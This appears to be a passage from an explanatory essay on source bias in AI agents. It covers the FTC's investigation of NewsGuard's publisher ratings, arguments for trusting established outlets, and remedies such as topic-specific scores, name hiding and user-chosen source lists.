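Companies that rate publishers face similar accusations, and the US government has become involved. NewsGuard rates over 35,000 publishers and sells its ratings to advertisers and others. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, demanded records of NewsGuard's ratings, methods and customers going back to 2018. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, had earlier accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media.

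In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson says that the investigation concerns collusion, not speech, and that the demand to NewsGuard was one of 17 still outstanding. If competing advertising agencies agree to use the same lists of unsuitable publishers, an outlet on those lists can lose much of its income at once. In its petition, NewsGuard (2026) called the demand retaliation for its journalism. It denied favouring the left, and noted that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC and the conservative Daily Caller higher than the liberal Daily Kos. A few pairs of outlets can't settle whether the ratings are biased overall, because critics could choose other pairs.

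NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the FTC dropped its demand in April, saying that a settlement with three advertising companies had made the records unnecessary. A judge then refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeal judges questioned its lawyer about that harm on 6 October. They do not appear to have ruled by early December.

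But in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, another judge blocked a similar demand to Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog. She ruled in August 2025 that the demand was probably retaliation, according to Chen and Moore (2025), and the FTC appealed.

The settlements may affect NewsGuard more than the demand did. The FTC says the six largest advertising agencies are all now under such orders. The trade publication MediaPost reported that the terms proposed in April would stop agencies from using a third party's journalistic standards to decide where to direct adverts. They would also ban lists of approved or rejected publishers unless a particular client asked for one.

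These orders apply to advertising agencies, not to AI companies. But a rating service that loses customers may rate fewer outlets or soften its judgements, and agents that use its scores would have worse information. A developer who relies on a single rating service is exposed to that service's mistakes and to the pressure governments and publishers put on it.

### The case for established sources

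Many established institutions have earned their standing. Journalists, politicians and rival experts may have spent decades looking for errors in a national statistics office's figures, so its good reputation reflects a great deal of checking. The office also has a lot to lose by publishing something false, whereas someone who set up a website last week can abandon it and start another.

In 2001 Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem mathematically. If people can freely change their names, a community that trusts newcomers rewards those who cheat and come back under a new name. Friedman and Resnick concluded that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable, although it is unfair to honest ones, and that no other arrangement does much better. New websites are very cheap to set up, so the same reasoning applies to the web.

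Treating reliable and unreliable sources alike would also spread errors. Suppose one unfamiliar site in 20 is right 95% of the time and the others are right half the time. On average, unfamiliar sites would be wrong 48% of the time. An agent that divided its questions evenly between these sites and an established outlet with 85% accuracy would be wrong 31% of the time, compared with 15% if it used only the established outlet.

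An unequal share of citations does not prove that a rule is biased. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues reported in 2024 that conservatives on Twitter shared more links to low-quality news sites than liberals did. This held even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people, or Republicans alone, judged the sites' quality. A neutral rule against low-quality sites would therefore remove more of the news shared by conservatives than by liberals.

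These are good reasons to give an unknown source little trust at first, but they don't justify avoiding collecting evidence about it or ignoring that evidence once it exists. They are also much weaker for many of the outlets that matter in Latin America. A national newspaper in Colombia may have published for a century, and an agent that treats it as unknown has failed to look up its record.

### Remedies

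Hiding source names while a model judges the content weakens its source preferences but doesn't remove them, as Song and colleagues found with shops and hotels. Dai and colleagues reject this remedy because names help models distinguish reputable journalism from unverified claims, and hiding them could make planted pages more effective. Hiding names might work better for a single step, such as having a model list the evidence in each article before it sees who published it. The model could then use the names when deciding what to believe.

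Another approach is to keep the outlets' names but try to reduce their influence. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes software that does this by automatically adjusting the prompt. The software reduced the measured bias, but that doesn't show that an agent would choose more accurate sources.

Scoring sources separately on each topic helps small specialists. A local newspaper can't match Reuters's overall record but may do better on its own town council. Each score should also show how much evidence it rests on. A source with no record and a source with 500 true statements out of 1,000 might both score 50%, but only the first is worth testing. Someone still has to test a source on a topic before it can earn a score there, so this remedy depends on agents trying unproven sources.

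An outlet can appeal a mistaken rating only if it knows about the rating and has the staff to contest it. A small newspaper in Peru will probably never find out that an agent overlooks it, while a well-funded lobby group can appeal repeatedly. A developer could instead make every rating expire after a year and regularly test a random sample of unrated outlets, so that corrections depend less on who complains.

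When a rating service publishes its criteria, outsiders can check whether it follows them, and newcomers can see what they need to do. Propagandists can also see what to imitate, so the criteria should give more weight to things that are hard to fake, such as a record of accurate reporting.

**User-chosen lists** let users, rather than the developer, decide which sources to trust. The FTC's settlement terms similarly allow lists that a client requests. A doctor may know better than any AI company which journals matter in her field. But most users will probably keep the default list, and some of those who change it will pick outlets that agree with them. An agent can follow a user's list and still say when strong evidence from other sources contradicts the listed ones.

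When a famous source and an obscure one contradict each other and each has its own evidence, it is useful for the agent to present both accounts instead of quietly siding with the famous one. Presenting both sides of every dispute would make fringe claims look as well supported as established findings, so the agent should also explain which side has the better evidence.

None of these remedies helps sources that never appear in the search results. An agent can find more of these sources by searching in the local language and looking for the main newspapers of the country where an event took place. The local language alone won't be enough, since local users in the study by Kerche and colleagues searched in their own language and still got most of their news from elsewhere.
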